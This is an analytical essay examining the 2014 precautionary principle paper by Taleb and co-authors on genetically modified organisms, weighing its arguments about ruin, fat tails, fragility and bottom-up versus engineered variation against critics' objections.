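# Top-down and bottom-up variation in Taleb's precautionary argument

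## The 2014 paper and its argument about ruin

The precautionary principle is the rule that serious suspected harm can justify restraint before there is scientific proof of the harm. Governments put versions of it into international environmental declarations in the early 1990s. Critics object that, applied consistently, it would forbid nearly everything, since nearly everything carries some suspected harm. In 2014 Taleb and four co-authors offered a version that they thought avoided this objection because it applies only to the risk of ruin, meaning a loss from which a system cannot recover, such as extinction. They argued that genetically modified organisms (GMOs), above all crops, carry this risk and should be severely limited.

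In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call this the "non-naive" version. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former trader who teaches risk engineering at New York University and wrote *The Black Swan*. Rupert Read is a philosopher, Raphael Douady is a mathematician, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam study complex systems.

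Taleb set out most of the argument before the paper, in *To Stewart Brand* (2013), an open letter to the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, where he also mentioned that he and Read were working on a principle. By March 2014 Taleb, Bar-Yam and Read had a draft, and the Genetic Literacy Project reported on it in *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb warns of unpredictable dangers from GMOs* (2014). The five-author version reached the preprint server arXiv in October. The project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, still marks it "Under revision". In *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, a reply to critics, Taleb called genetic modification "a subplot" that the first version did not discuss, though GMOs were the first policy example in his 2013 letter.

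The whole argument has four steps:

1. Engineered changes have fat tails, which means that one extreme event can dominate the total of their effects.
2. Those effects spread through connections to the whole system, in this case the world's ecosystems and food supply.
3. Ruin is therefore possible.
4. So nobody should go ahead until the people proposing the change have shown, to near-certainty, that it is safe.

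The first step rests on a contrast with evolution and breeding, where changes start small and local and the bad ones die out before they spread. Getting from the third step to the fourth also requires the ideas that small risks of ruin accumulate and that ruin is an infinite harm.

### How small risks accumulate

Gamblers who lose all their money cannot place the next bet, however good its odds. Probability theorists call a state that a process can enter but cannot leave an absorbing barrier. Taleb and colleagues argue that a society which keeps taking small chances of ruin will eventually hit this barrier, and so should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

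Suppose every exposure carries the same probability *p* of ruin. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of ruin by then is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The paper's example of a small risk is one in ten thousand. At that level, the chance of ruin is 1% after a hundred exposures, 63% after ten thousand, and 99% after about 46,000.

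The formula is right, but it assumes that *p* never falls. If the risk halves at each exposure, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 to one in 40,000 and so on, total risk stays below 0.02% forever. In general, ruin is certain in the long run only if the successive probabilities add up to infinity, and even then it can take extremely long to become likely. If the risk is one in 10,000 at the first exposure, one in 20,000 at the second, one in 30,000 at the third and so on, ruin is eventually certain, but the number of exposures needed to reach a 63% chance has more than 4,300 digits.

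The formula also assumes that the exposures are independent. If there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a particular gene is disastrous, planting it in ten thousand fields leaves the risk at about one in ten thousand, because the same gene is either disastrous or it isn't. The risk would rise to 63% if ten thousand different genes were planted, each with an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster.

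Taleb partly answers this in his later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), where he adds up risks of different kinds. Someone who rides a motorcycle, smokes, flies a propeller plane and joins the mafia can expect to die young, even if each habit looks tolerable alone. On this view, society's risk comes from the whole stream of new technologies, because each new one adds another chance of ruin. That seems reasonable, but it makes *p* a property of innovation in general, and the arithmetic gives no reason to single out crops.

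The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk raised this point early, observing in *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that the same reasoning would cover conventional plant breeding and space travel. He also took the blogger Stuart Hayashi's summary of the argument and replaced "harm" with "benefit" throughout. In the altered version, any one genetically modified crop is unlikely to do enormous good, but over enough time one of them surely will, so we should promote the technology.

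The reversal is a fair objection to the bare claim that rare things happen eventually, but it is weaker when ruin is an absorbing barrier. If each exposure has a probability *p* of ruin and *q* of a great benefit, the benefit comes first with probability *q*/(*p* + *q*), which is 91% when *q* is ten times *p*. But ruin can usually still follow the benefit, and it prevents all later benefits. The important exception is a benefit that makes ruin less likely.

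### Which risks the principle covers

"The Precautionary Principle" limits where its rule applies by sorting exposures in two ways. The first is by how much a single event can contribute to the total. In a thin-tailed domain, such as body weight, no single event makes up a large share, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. In a fat-tailed domain, such as wealth, a single event can dominate, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion. The second is by whether harm stays where it happens (local) or spreads (systemic). Together these distinctions give four quadrants, and the rule applies only to exposures that are both fat-tailed and systemic.

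| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | I: safe | II: safe, with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | III: safe, with rigorous risk management | IV: precautionary principle |

"The Precautionary Principle" answers the familiar objection that a cautious person could never cross the road. One pedestrian's death does not cause other pedestrians to die, and road deaths across a population are thin-tailed, so ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is appropriate for crossing the road.

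Nuclear power is their main comparison. A reactor accident can do great damage, but Taleb and colleagues hold that harm from small-scale use stays local and that scientists have studied it extensively, so a cost-benefit analysis means something. They would invoke the principle against nuclear power in large quantities, and they leave the threshold to "direct analysis". GMOs, they argue, are systemic even in small amounts. Modified plants can cross with wild ones, after which nobody can separate the two. The food reaches nearly everyone too: by 2014 almost 90% of corn and 94% of soybeans in the United States were genetically modified. (Taleb disclosed in the paper that the main American association of nuclear operators had paid him for lecturing in 2011.)

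Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, called the comparison "bewildering". He overstated his case by writing that Taleb and his co-authors had declared "nuclear holocaust" a local risk, when they were discussing power stations. Still, their appeal to extensive study is somewhat odd, because they also insist that a record of past safety cannot rule out ruin. Study can help only once harm is known to be local, so the nuclear exemption has to rest on locality alone.

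The argument has a larger gap when applied to GMOs. "The Precautionary Principle" holds that analysts can establish that a risk is systemic by looking at how connected the system is, without identifying any specific harm. This is plausible as a way to judge how far an effect could spread, but a gene that turns up in every field on Earth and does nothing is a systemic exposure with no risk of ruin. Widespread planting therefore puts a crop in the right-hand column of the table, but only a separate argument about tails can put it in the bottom row.

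Taleb and his co-authors are unwilling to let biologists settle that question. They compare the biologist to a carpenter who builds roulette wheels but whom nobody would consult about the odds. Lusk, in *Taleb on GMOs*, replied that the probabilist still has to know how many slots the wheel has and whether it is balanced. He is surely right, since in roulette someone has already supplied the probabilities.

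### Is the cost of ruin infinite?

Accumulation alone would justify a lot of caution about ruin, but it would not rule out trade-offs. The paper rules them out by defining harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. Permanent destruction therefore adds up to infinite harm, which is still infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. Since gains are, in the paper's words, "necessarily finite", no gain can compensate for any chance of ruin, and cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

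The definition is too broad. Steven Novella, in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), asked whether it covers any permanent harm, however small. By the authors' own sum, it does. The extinction of a beetle species is permanent, and a small constant loss added up over endless time is infinite, just as a large one is. Permanent gains, such as eradicating a disease, are infinite by the same reasoning, so weighing them against permanent harms means subtracting one infinity from another, which has no defined result.

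Infinite harm also makes it impossible to choose the lesser danger. A one-in-ten chance of extinction and a one-in-a-trillion chance have the same infinite expected harm, though any reasonable person would prefer the second.

The obvious repair is to treat ruin as an enormous but finite loss. A reader commenting on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the paper's own premises imply this: if each human life has bounded value and the universe lasts a bounded time, extinction destroys a finite amount of value. Novella imagined a fusion experiment that would give humanity cheap clean power but had a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the Earth, and he would take the bet. With eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 0.008 expected deaths. Including a future population a million times larger raises the figure to about 8,000, a serious loss but one that clean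 power might well outweigh. A reasonable person could still refuse, but the refusal would depend on how much the future is worth and how good the one-in-a-trillion estimate is, both of which are ordinary inputs to a cost-benefit analysis.

Another objection is that this is Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. The Noenthuda blog post *GM crops, Kiran Shaw, NN Taleb and Pascal's Wager* (2014) drew the parallel. Gelman, though sympathetic to treating global risks differently from individual ones, saw something of the "one-sided bet" in the argument, a fallacy of which he considers the wager an example. The paper's project page lists a separate note titled "Why the PP has nothing to do with Pascal's wager".

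The paper offers some grounds for that denial. Nobody has proved that the Loch Ness monster does not exist, but Taleb and his co-authors argue that even a real monster could harm only people near the lake. They dismiss the worry that scratching one's nose might set off a global disaster, because nature has survived trillions of disturbances of that size. They say some risks are "practically of probability zero". In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read likewise asks for a real possibility of very large harm, not a merely logical one.

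These restrictions are sensible, and they stop the principle from forbidding everything, but they are hard to reconcile with treating ruin as infinitely bad. If ruin is infinitely bad, even a *practically* zero probability of it outweighs every benefit. The paper accepts this when it states that mere uncertainty around an expected probability of zero "results in infinities". Ignoring some chances because they are too small means treating ruin as finitely bad. The principle then needs a threshold below which chances can be ignored, which the paper does not give.

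### When holding back is also dangerous

In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, a post on his blog Conjectures and Refutations, Alan Forrester attacked the assumption that abstaining is safe. He drew on the physicist David Deutsch, who calls the precautionary principle "blind pessimism". On this view, existing knowledge is full of errors, some of them possibly fatal to civilisation. The only protection is to find and correct them faster, so a society that holds back new knowledge leaves those dangers in place.

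The ruin arithmetic supports Forrester on this point. Suppose the world faces a background risk of ruin of one in 10,000 each year. Ruin is then still eventually certain even if people abstain from everything new. Suppose a technology adds a risk of one in 100,000 a year but halves the background risk. Over ten thousand years, the chance of ruin falls from 63% to 45%. A rule against adding any risk of ruin would prohibit the technology and leave everyone in more danger.

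Read has since made room for such cases. In the abstract of his 2016 talk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *The Precautionary Principle reworked*, the principle is to seek non-ruinous paths "unless we are in a genuine triage situation", where cost-benefit calculation may be unavoidable. If Deutsch is right about the state of human knowledge, this exception covers everyone all the time. The disagreement is then about whether a non-ruinous path exists. For GM crops, the authors think continuing with conventional breeding is plainly such a path.

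For existing threats, they generally advise taking something away, which they call *via negativa*. A new intervention, even one meant to prevent harm, has side effects that nobody can trace through a complex system, and these may create the danger it was supposed to avert. Taleb had said in 2013 that we cannot predict the effects of adding something new, but we can predict the effect of removing something that was not historically there, such as smoking or carbon pollution.

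This is a good rule of thumb but a weaker general principle. Removing a technology from a system that has come to depend on it is also an intervention, and Novella pointed out that a ban on GMOs would mean relying more on other farming methods with risks of their own. The authors also go beyond subtraction, recommending "introducing boundaries, barriers and separations" to stop shocks from spreading. And some threats, such as an approaching asteroid, are not caused by any human activity that could be removed.

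Forgone benefits raise a milder version of the same problem. Lusk gave the example of penicillin, which had immense benefits but unknown risks at first; a precautionary regime might have shelved it. The paper exempts antibiotics only "provided the scale remains limited to the local", and the world did not use them that way. Its appendix even lists resistant bacteria among the unintended effects. Read strictly, the exemption would not have covered penicillin as it was actually used, so Lusk's example is stronger than it first appears.

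Taleb answered the complaint that there is no progress without risk by saying that fewer than 0.1% of new technologies turn out to be improvements. This shows that newness alone is no reason to adopt a technology. It also suggests that a few successes account for most of the gain, which would mean that benefits have fat tails too.

Taleb and his coauthors sharply reject hunger as a reason to grow GMOs, calling the argument "no different from urging people to play Russian roulette" to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy and propose that the United States turn less corn into ethanol. They say ethanol uses over 40% of the crop, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people. As alternatives to golden rice, which scientists engineered to contain a precursor of vitamin A, they suggest older remedies such as adding the vitamin to food.

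The point about alternatives holds wherever they exist and reach the people who need them. The roulette comparison is weaker, because a player knows that the gun is loaded and that the odds are one in six, whereas it is disputed whether GMOs carry any risk of ruin. If they do, preventing famine doesn't justify using them, since humanity can recover from a famine, but if they don't, refusing them on these grounds causes deaths with no benefit.

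### Who has to prove what

The fourth step in the 2014 paper's argument puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action. The paper presents this as the precautionary principle and quotes the best-known official text in a footnote, Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. The Rio principle is quite different. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This removes an excuse for doing nothing, but it does not require anyone to prove an activity safe, and the words "cost-effective" still let states take costs into account.

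Tagliabue called the authors' wording "a major change in the spirit and the letter" of the principle and complained that they had not clearly justified it. He is right about the change, though the 2014 version is both stricter and narrower than Rio. It demands far more from the proposer, but only when ruin is at stake, while Rio covers any serious damage. His complaint about justification is less fair, because the authors justify shifting the burden with the ruin argument, and the shift is as sound as that argument.

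The burden of proof is very heavy. "The Precautionary Principle" holds that a clean record of several or even many trials proves nothing, and statistics support this. To be 95% confident that the risk per exposure is below one in 10,000, one would need about 30,000 independent exposures without ruin. If the true risk were one in 10,000, the testing itself would have a 95% chance of ending the world. Taleb did say he would accept a critic's demonstration that the activity has thin tails or no systemic effects, and so lies outside the fourth quadrant. A seed company would therefore gain little by citing its safety record. It would have to show that its crops share the properties that the paper attributes to ordinary breeding, where a harmful variety is supposed to fail in a few fields before it can reach the rest.

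## How small local changes are supposed to limit harm

In bottom-up variation, such as breeding and evolution, a new plant differs slightly from its parents and grows first in one place, where it has to cope with the local soil, weather and pests. If it does badly, it leaves few offspring and the variety dies out nearby. Otherwise it spreads a little further and meets new conditions, where it may still fail. By the time a variety is common, it has come through many trials, so a serious fault should have shown up while the variety was still rare and could do little harm. Taleb and colleagues think the slow pace provides the safety, because the number of copies rises "only gradually during the process in which success is determined".

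In a top-down intervention, engineers choose a change for one intended effect, such as resistance to a weedkiller. Taleb and his co-authors argue that this disturbs many interdependent factors at once, and that growers then plant the result over huge areas before anyone knows how it behaves there. They add that selection cannot remove bad variants if new ones arrive too quickly.

Selection removes variants that fail to reproduce, which are not always the ones that do harm. The authors argue that if New World crops such as potatoes had damaged their surroundings, the damage would have stopped them from spreading. That is true only if the damage also hurts the plant. A weed that smothers its neighbours spreads because of the harm it does. Past selection is also a poor guide to how a variant will behave in new surroundings. In the authors' own example, a virus that has become fairly mild in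 its usual animal host can be deadly when it jumps to humans.

### Selection against engineering

The biologist Trevor Charles, who reviewed the paper in 2014, objected that natural selection has never governed crop breeding, since people do the choosing. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle* (2014), the five authors replied that they did not object to human involvement in itself. They distinguished "non-recursive engineering" from "incremental evolutionary-recursive" approaches. A process is recursive if each round of change starts from the survivors of the previous round, so a farmer who saves the best seed every year meets the condition, as does a wild meadow. They also accepted that either process can produce the same mutation, or even the same transfer of a gene between species, but the processes differ in whether the resulting organism has been through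 selection.

The distinction between top-down and bottom-up variation is much better than the one between natural and artificial, but it doesn't separate genetic engineering from conventional breeding. If scientists inserted a gene into a plant and growers then spread the plant slowly, dropping it wherever it did badly, most of its history would be bottom-up. A conventional cross of two old varieties would lack most of the safeguards of bottom-up variation if a seed company sold it on every continent the next spring.

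The authors nevertheless define GMOs by technique, as organisms whose genes someone has modified in a targeted way to get an intended effect. They also end their answer on this point with "No amount of human selection will put a fish gene in a tomato!!", which is about what the plant contains, not how anyone tested it. The Parrott Lab, a plant-breeding group at the University of Georgia, complained that the paper never makes clear how human-made gene transfer differs in kind from natural transfer. The reply to Charles gives the history of selection as the difference, but this is a reason to regulate how fast a variety spreads, regardless of who made it or how.

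Charles also raised invasive species, which evolved bottom-up and still wreck ecosystems. The authors answered that such species are dangerous because they have left the setting in which they evolved, and that every setting is foreign to a GMO. This exaggerates, because an engineered plant inherits nearly all its genes from ancestors that already grew in some setting. But they could fairly say that no ecosystem has a long record with the new combination of genes.

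### Why designers might miss the danger

Taleb and his co-authors distrust design partly because of experience in engineering. They cite a 2003 conference paper by Bar-Yam on the failures of systems engineering, the discipline of planning large projects with many interacting parts. Their main example is an attempt to modernise air traffic control, which cost $3–6 billion and ended without changing any part of the system because nobody could evaluate the risks of switching over. Planners have to know which conditions a system will meet, but they can't list them all in a complex environment. Taleb and his co-authors say engineers have responded by imitating evolution, setting up a platform with rules and letting people make small changes and test them in real use. Their examples are the internet, Wikipedia and iPhone apps.

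The air traffic case supports the claim about foresight, but it is an odd illustration of runaway harm. The engineers could not show that the new system was safe, so they did not install it, and the loss was financial. The successful examples don't fit the argument well either. Millions of people improve the internet piece by piece, but they all depend on shared protocols, and a flaw in one of those could affect everyone at once, however small and local their own changes are.

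In December 2015 Taleb and colleagues added a note to their project page describing the problem of foresight in terms of computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. According to the page, transgenic techniques "make us jump one complexity class". The underlying worry is that there are too many combinations to test. A laboratory might be able to examine all 435 pairs of thirty factors, but not the more than one billion possible subsets.

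That is a good reason to doubt that anyone can test every interaction in advance. But a complexity class describes how much work a search takes, not how likely it is to find a disaster. A billion untested combinations might all be harmless. Any change that affects many interacting genes also produces this growth in combinations, so the argument needs a reason to think transgenic changes interact more dangerously than others.

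### One big fall and many small ones

The case for small changes also rests on fragility, an idea Taleb developed in his book *Antifragile*. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains the terms with everyday examples. A glass is fragile because it does best when nobody disturbs it, while a rock is robust because disturbance makes little difference. Something antifragile gains from disturbance. For example, someone who holds an option to buy oil at today's price can gain a lot if the price jumps, but can lose only what the option cost. Small-scale tinkering is similar because a failed trial does little harm and people can copy a success.

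In a draft of the book, Taleb (2012) contrasts a large stone with the same weight of pebbles. The 2014 paper repeats that comparison and adds one about falls. A ten-metre fall causes more than ten times the injury of a one-metre fall, and more than a thousand times the injury of a one-centimetre fall. In general, a thing is fragile if one shock of size *X* does more harm than *k* shocks of size *X*/*k*. If injury grows with the square of the height, for example, one ten-metre fall does 100 units of harm, ten one-metre falls do 10 in total, and a thousand one-centimetre falls do 0.1.

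Variability is bad for anything with this kind of response. Falling one metre twice does 2 units of harm, but falling two metres once and not at all the other time does 4, even though the average height is the same. This is what the authors mean when they define fragility as being "harmed by uncertainty".

Taleb and his co-authors think that small shocks must do disproportionately less damage than large ones to everything breakable that still exists. Taleb had already argued this in his letter to Stewart Brand, using a coffee cup. Millions of earthquakes occur every year, and if each tiny tremor did its proportional share of damage, the cup would have broken long ago. The argument works for a cup, but "everything" is too strong. Tyres lose a little tread on every kilometre, and they still exist because factories keep making them.

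Adam Merberg, a mathematician who criticised the paper on his blog, objected that whether something counts as fragile under its definition depends on the choice of units. His example was earthquakes, where one step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. If the harm to a building doubles with each step, the building is fragile when earthquakes are measured by magnitude, because the harm accelerates. It is not fragile when they are measured by energy, because 32 times the energy does only twice the harm, so the harm grows more and more slowly.

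Taleb replied to critics that changing the scale without also converting the probabilities is an elementary error. Once the probabilities are converted, the expected harm is the same, since a cup that breaks in a magnitude 6 earthquake breaks whichever scale is used. He is right that expected harm does not depend on the units, but the shape of the curve does, and the paper's informal definition is about the shape. Comparing one large shock with many small ones requires a quantity that can sensibly be divided up, such as height or weight. The authors never say what that quantity is for a genetic change.

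Fragility also fits GMOs less well than it fits pollution. The authors infer from fragility that polluting a little is much safer than polluting a lot, and they advise spreading human impact over many unrelated kinds of pollutant, as a cautious investor splits money equally among *n* funds. But they hold that GMOs are dangerous even in small amounts, because plants multiply. The shock that matters is then how far the plants eventually spread, even if they started from a few seeds.

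### When a single event makes up the total

Under the central limit theorem, the total of many independent effects, each with finite variance, roughly follows a bell curve whose spread grows only with the square root of their number. Totals so large that hundreds of things would have to go wrong together become extremely rare. Taleb and colleagues argue that interdependence removes this protection and so allows fat tails. Their example is the 2008 financial crash. Banks had become so entangled that one failure could cause others, but data since the 1980s had looked calm, and people who relied on it missed the danger.

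Independence is not enough by itself, though, as the paper's own appendix shows. It defines fat tails by the subexponential condition, which applies to *independent* draws *X*₁ and *X*₂ from the same distribution of positive quantities:

P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *x*) / P(*X*₁ > *x*) → 2 as *x* grows.

The limit is 2 because, for a large enough *x*, practically the only way for the sum to exceed *x* is for one of the two draws to exceed it alone, and either draw could do so. *Fat Tails*, a set of online notes, quotes Taleb's example of two people picked at random who have £36 million between them. The most likely split is about £35,999,000 and £1,000, rather than £18 million each. By contrast, if two people together weigh 300 kilograms, both are probably heavy.

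An extreme total can therefore come from independent effects that differ enormously in size, as the appendix describes, or from modest effects that all happen together, as in the argument about connected ecosystems. The two accounts are consistent if a whole outbreak counts as one event. What matters then is how much outbreaks vary in size, which depends on the crops and diseases involved and can't be worked out from the formula.

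The main text also wrongly describes power laws as fat-tailed "especially with larger exponents". Smaller exponents produce fatter tails. In a simple power law, the chance that an event exceeds *x* is *x*^(−*α*), so one event in a hundred exceeds 100 when *α* = 1, but only one in a million does when *α* = 3. The appendix describes this correctly, as does a graph that labels *α* = 1 "extremely fat-tailed" and *α* = 2 "less fat-tailed". The argument doesn't depend on the error.

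A more important objection from Merberg concerns the appendix's step from the limit above to the statement that a sum "has the same magnitude" as its largest term. Merberg argued that the sum keeps growing as events accumulate. Taleb replied that the maximum tends to grow too, so the distribution of their ratio does not change with time.

This is false for most fat-tailed distributions, because the largest event's share of the total shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows whenever the average event size is finite. For a power law with *α* = 2 and a minimum of 1, the largest of a thousand events typically makes up about 2% of the total, and the largest of a million about 0.06%. The largest event keeps a lasting share only for the most extreme power laws, with *α* below 1. At *α* = ½, the total averages about twice the largest event in the long run.

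In a footnote, Taleb retreated to a narrower claim that *if* the total is extremely large, one huge event is the more likely cause. This is what the subexponential condition means, and he was right that the paper had stated the restriction a few lines earlier. But the caption to the paper's picture of top-down design omits the restriction and states that a single deviation "will eventually dominate the sum". Steven Novella, in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs*, called the argument mathematically rigorous but biologically naive, which slightly overstates the rigor of the mathematics.

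### A thousand fields

The chance of a very large loss depends heavily on whether failures happen together. Suppose a thousand fields each have a 1% chance of losing one unit of food. If the failures are independent, the average loss is 10 units, the standard deviation is about 3, and the chance of losing more than 30 units is less than one in ten million. If the fields either all fail or all survive, because they grow the same variety with the same hidden weakness, the average loss is still 10 units, but there is a 1% chance of losing all 1,000.

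Barriers help even if every field grows the same crop. Divide the land into ten isolated blocks of a hundred fields, so that each block fails or survives as a whole, independently of the others. The average loss is again 10, but the chance of losing everything falls to one in 10²⁰. (No loss here can exceed 1,000 units, so the example shows concentrated risk and not a fat tail in the formal sense.)

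Gelman (2015) thought correlation was the relevant idea in the whole dispute. He contrasted car crashes, which kill people more or less independently, with asteroid impacts and global wars, which kill many people at once. Crop losses can also be catastrophic, even if the average loss is tolerable, when many fields grow the same variety and fail together. This is true whether the variety came from a laboratory or a farmer's seed store.

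Gradual spread adds further protection. Let *e* be the chance that a variety has a fatal flaw, and *d* the chance that small trials reveal an existing flaw before everyone plants the variety. The chance of total loss is then *e*(1 − *d*). If *e* is 1% and trials reveal nine flaws in ten, that chance is 0.1%. This is the best argument for bottom-up variation, and it is strong for flaws that show up quickly in a single field. But gradual spread gives little protection against a flaw that takes thirty years to appear, or one that appears only when the crop is grown everywhere, because *d* is then close to zero for a bred variety as well.

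The origin of a variety therefore matters if it changes the chance of a flaw, the chance of catching it in time, or how far the damage spreads, and it could well do so. A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that breeders shuffle genes and keep what works, while the unexpected effects of engineering come from gaps in what engineers understand. Designs based on the same mistaken theory could all fail for the same reason, even if they contain different genes.

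That possibility deserves investigation, but it has to be studied by comparing the risk of an engineered crop with that of whatever farmers would plant instead. The engineered crop could turn out to be riskier or safer. Lusk, following the blogger Stuart Hayashi, likened the 2014 argument to an experiment without a control group.

Connections between fields can help limit harm as well as spread it. In a comment on *Antifragile*, reproduced in FoAM's *Antifragility Quotes*, Bar-Yam wrote that partitioned systems are more stable, while connected ones are more vulnerable but also have "more opportunities for collective action". For example, the seed trade that spreads a flawed variety can also deliver its replacement in time if people notice the flaw and respond quickly enough.

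### Has nature kept its disasters small?

The authors cite the history of life as evidence that bottom-up change is safe. Over billions of years, trillions of natural variations have occurred, and none has ended life on Earth. They conclude that nature is thin-tailed at the scale of the planet.

Mass extinctions are the obvious difficulty, and the paper acknowledges them. It attributes them to rare shocks, such as meteorite impacts and volcanic eruptions, whose effects travel through the air and the oceans. Extinctions caused by these shocks would not count against bottom-up variation, because the shocks are not products of evolution. But the authors also say that nobody knows how much of the extinction came from outside causes and how much came from one species' extinction leading to another's. If these cascades contributed much, local variation among species did not stop the harm from spreading.

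Oxygen is a harder case for this argument. Cyanobacteria evolved by the usual small steps, but the oxygen they released more than two billion years ago transformed the planet's atmosphere and probably killed many organisms that could not tolerate it.

Taleb and his co-authors reply that nature's tails may be fat over "sufficiently long time scales", since the major extinctions were millions of years apart. That view is reasonable for farm policy, which deals with much shorter periods. But it is hard to reconcile with the ruin argument, in which a small risk is intolerable because it is bound to come true eventually. That reasoning must apply to natural risks as well as engineered ones.

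Survival can also be misleading evidence about risk. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined what survivors can learn from their own past. Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of occurring in the last million years, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such worlds, the catastrophe never happens in 500, and humanity survives it in 50 of the other 500. So of the 550 worlds that still have people, 50, or about 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. People who took that 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero, so a clean record is no evidence about the risk of catastrophes that nobody could survive.

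Ćirković and colleagues wrote about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but their reasoning applies equally to a lethal mutation or a runaway species. Taleb and his co-authors write that without thin tails "we would not be here today". But anyone able to read that sentence is here today, whether their planet was safe or very lucky. The authors reject the same inference when defenders of GMOs make it, comparing it to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player lived. They would reply that nature has a vastly larger sample, but that does not help if the sample is missing every fatal result.

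The record still provides some information, because lesser disasters leave survivors. If evolution regularly produced organisms that devastated the planet, there should be many fossil traces of devastation that fell short of complete ruin. The major extinctions of the past 500 million years are few enough to suggest that such organisms are rare. But estimating the chance of complete ruin from these events means extrapolating beyond the worst one on record, which Taleb warns against when tails might be fat.

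The authors also give a physical reason for nature's stability, which is more convincing than the record of survival. Oceans, deserts, mountains and differences in climate stop most disturbances from travelling far. Even the largest forest fires burn out after covering only a small part of the globe. The big extinctions are clearest in the fossils of marine animals, while land plants and insects came through comparatively well, as one would expect if habitats are better connected in water than on land.

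But these barriers would hold back a designed organism as well as an evolved one, and global transport now carries both across them. The paper's caption on top-down design lists pandemics, invasive species, financial crises and monoculture as examples of the fat tails such design is supposed to produce. The typical pandemic virus or invasive weed, however, evolved bottom-up, and people then moved it.

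## Whether the distinction separates genetic engineering from breeding

The contrast between breeding and engineering justifies special rules for GMOs only if engineered crops differ from bred ones in how far their genes change, how much selection they face or how widely they spread. These seem to be questions for biologists. When Charles requested evidence, Taleb and colleagues returned to their roulette comparison and dismissed many of his requests as examples of the "carpenter fallacy". They wrote in their reply, which Gelman liked, that mathematical arguments "do not require biological citations".

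Lusk objected that Taleb had placed risk theorists above statisticians and statisticians above biologists, which left no biologist in a position to correct him. Taleb and his coauthors are right that knowing genetics does not make someone an expert on ecology or medicine, and that specialists missed the dangers of thalidomide and Vioxx. But the claim that breeding has thin tails is a claim about biology, so the limits of expertise are a reason to consult ecologists and doctors as well as geneticists.

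### How big is the change?

In 2004 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Safety of Genetically Engineered Foods*. The report ranked twelve ways of producing new crops by how likely they are to have unintended genetic effects. Taleb and his co-authors give the order in their reply to Charles:

| Rank (12 = most likely) | Method | Genetic engineering? |
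|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selection within a uniform population | No |
| 2 | Selection within a varied population | No |
| 3 | Crossing existing approved varieties | No |
| 4 | *Agrobacterium* transfer from a close relative | Yes |
| 5 | Crossing closely related species | No |
| 6 | Crossing distantly related species | No |
| 7 | Fusing cells from different plants | No |
| 8 | Using mutations that arise in cell culture | No |
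| 9 | Gene-gun transfer from a close relative | Yes |
| 10 | *Agrobacterium* transfer from a distant species | Yes |
| 11 | Gene-gun transfer from a distant species | Yes |
| 12 | Mutation breeding | No |

*Agrobacterium* is a soil bacterium that naturally inserts some of its DNA into plants, and engineers use it to insert genes they choose. A gene gun fires DNA-coated particles into plant cells. In mutation breeding, breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants.

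The ranking does not separate genetic engineering from breeding. Mutation breeding ranks as the most likely to cause surprises, and one form of gene transfer ranks below crossing two closely related species with pollen.

The authors answered that three of the top four methods are genetic engineering. That is true, and it suggests that engineering causes more surprises on average. But it does not support their conclusion that conventional techniques "carry much less uncertainty", because mutation breeding is a conventional technique. They also wrote that mutation breeding "comes close to the same level of concern" as the three engineering methods, but it ranks above all of them.

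They made a stronger point in noting that the list covers genetic effects, and that ecological effects might rank differently. A working gene from a distant species immediately changes what a plant makes, whereas a random mutation often has no noticeable effect. They also argued that heavy mutation tends to kill a plant before making it dangerous, while an engineer can keep a plant healthy and leave a hidden problem in it.

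This is plausible, but breeding can also produce a healthy plant with a hidden problem. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, a conventional cross that made excellent crisps. They withdrew it in 1970 because it contained too much of the potato's natural toxin.

Both sides have tried to settle the question by measuring how much DNA changes. Taleb and his co-authors use Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences differ, and say that an engineered plant usually differs more from its parent than a mutant does. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Logic for using precautionary principle with GMOs faulty* summarises Hayashi's opposite view, that putting one fish gene into a tomato may rearrange less DNA than an ordinary cross, which shuffles thousands of genes. Neither count measures danger, because one changed letter can disable an important gene while thousands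 of changes can have no effect.

Tagliabue compared finished crops instead. Amflora potatoes are transgenic, meaning that engineers gave them genes from another species, and "Super" potatoes came from mutation breeding, but both lack the same type of starch. Transgenic Roundup Ready maize and mutant Clearfield maize each tolerate a weedkiller. He asked why anyone should fear one crop and not the other. The maize comparison is loose because the two crops tolerate different weedkillers, but the potatoes are a close match. If the transgenic potato is more dangerous, the difference must come from side effects, and according to the National Academies' ranking, those are at least as likely in the mutant.

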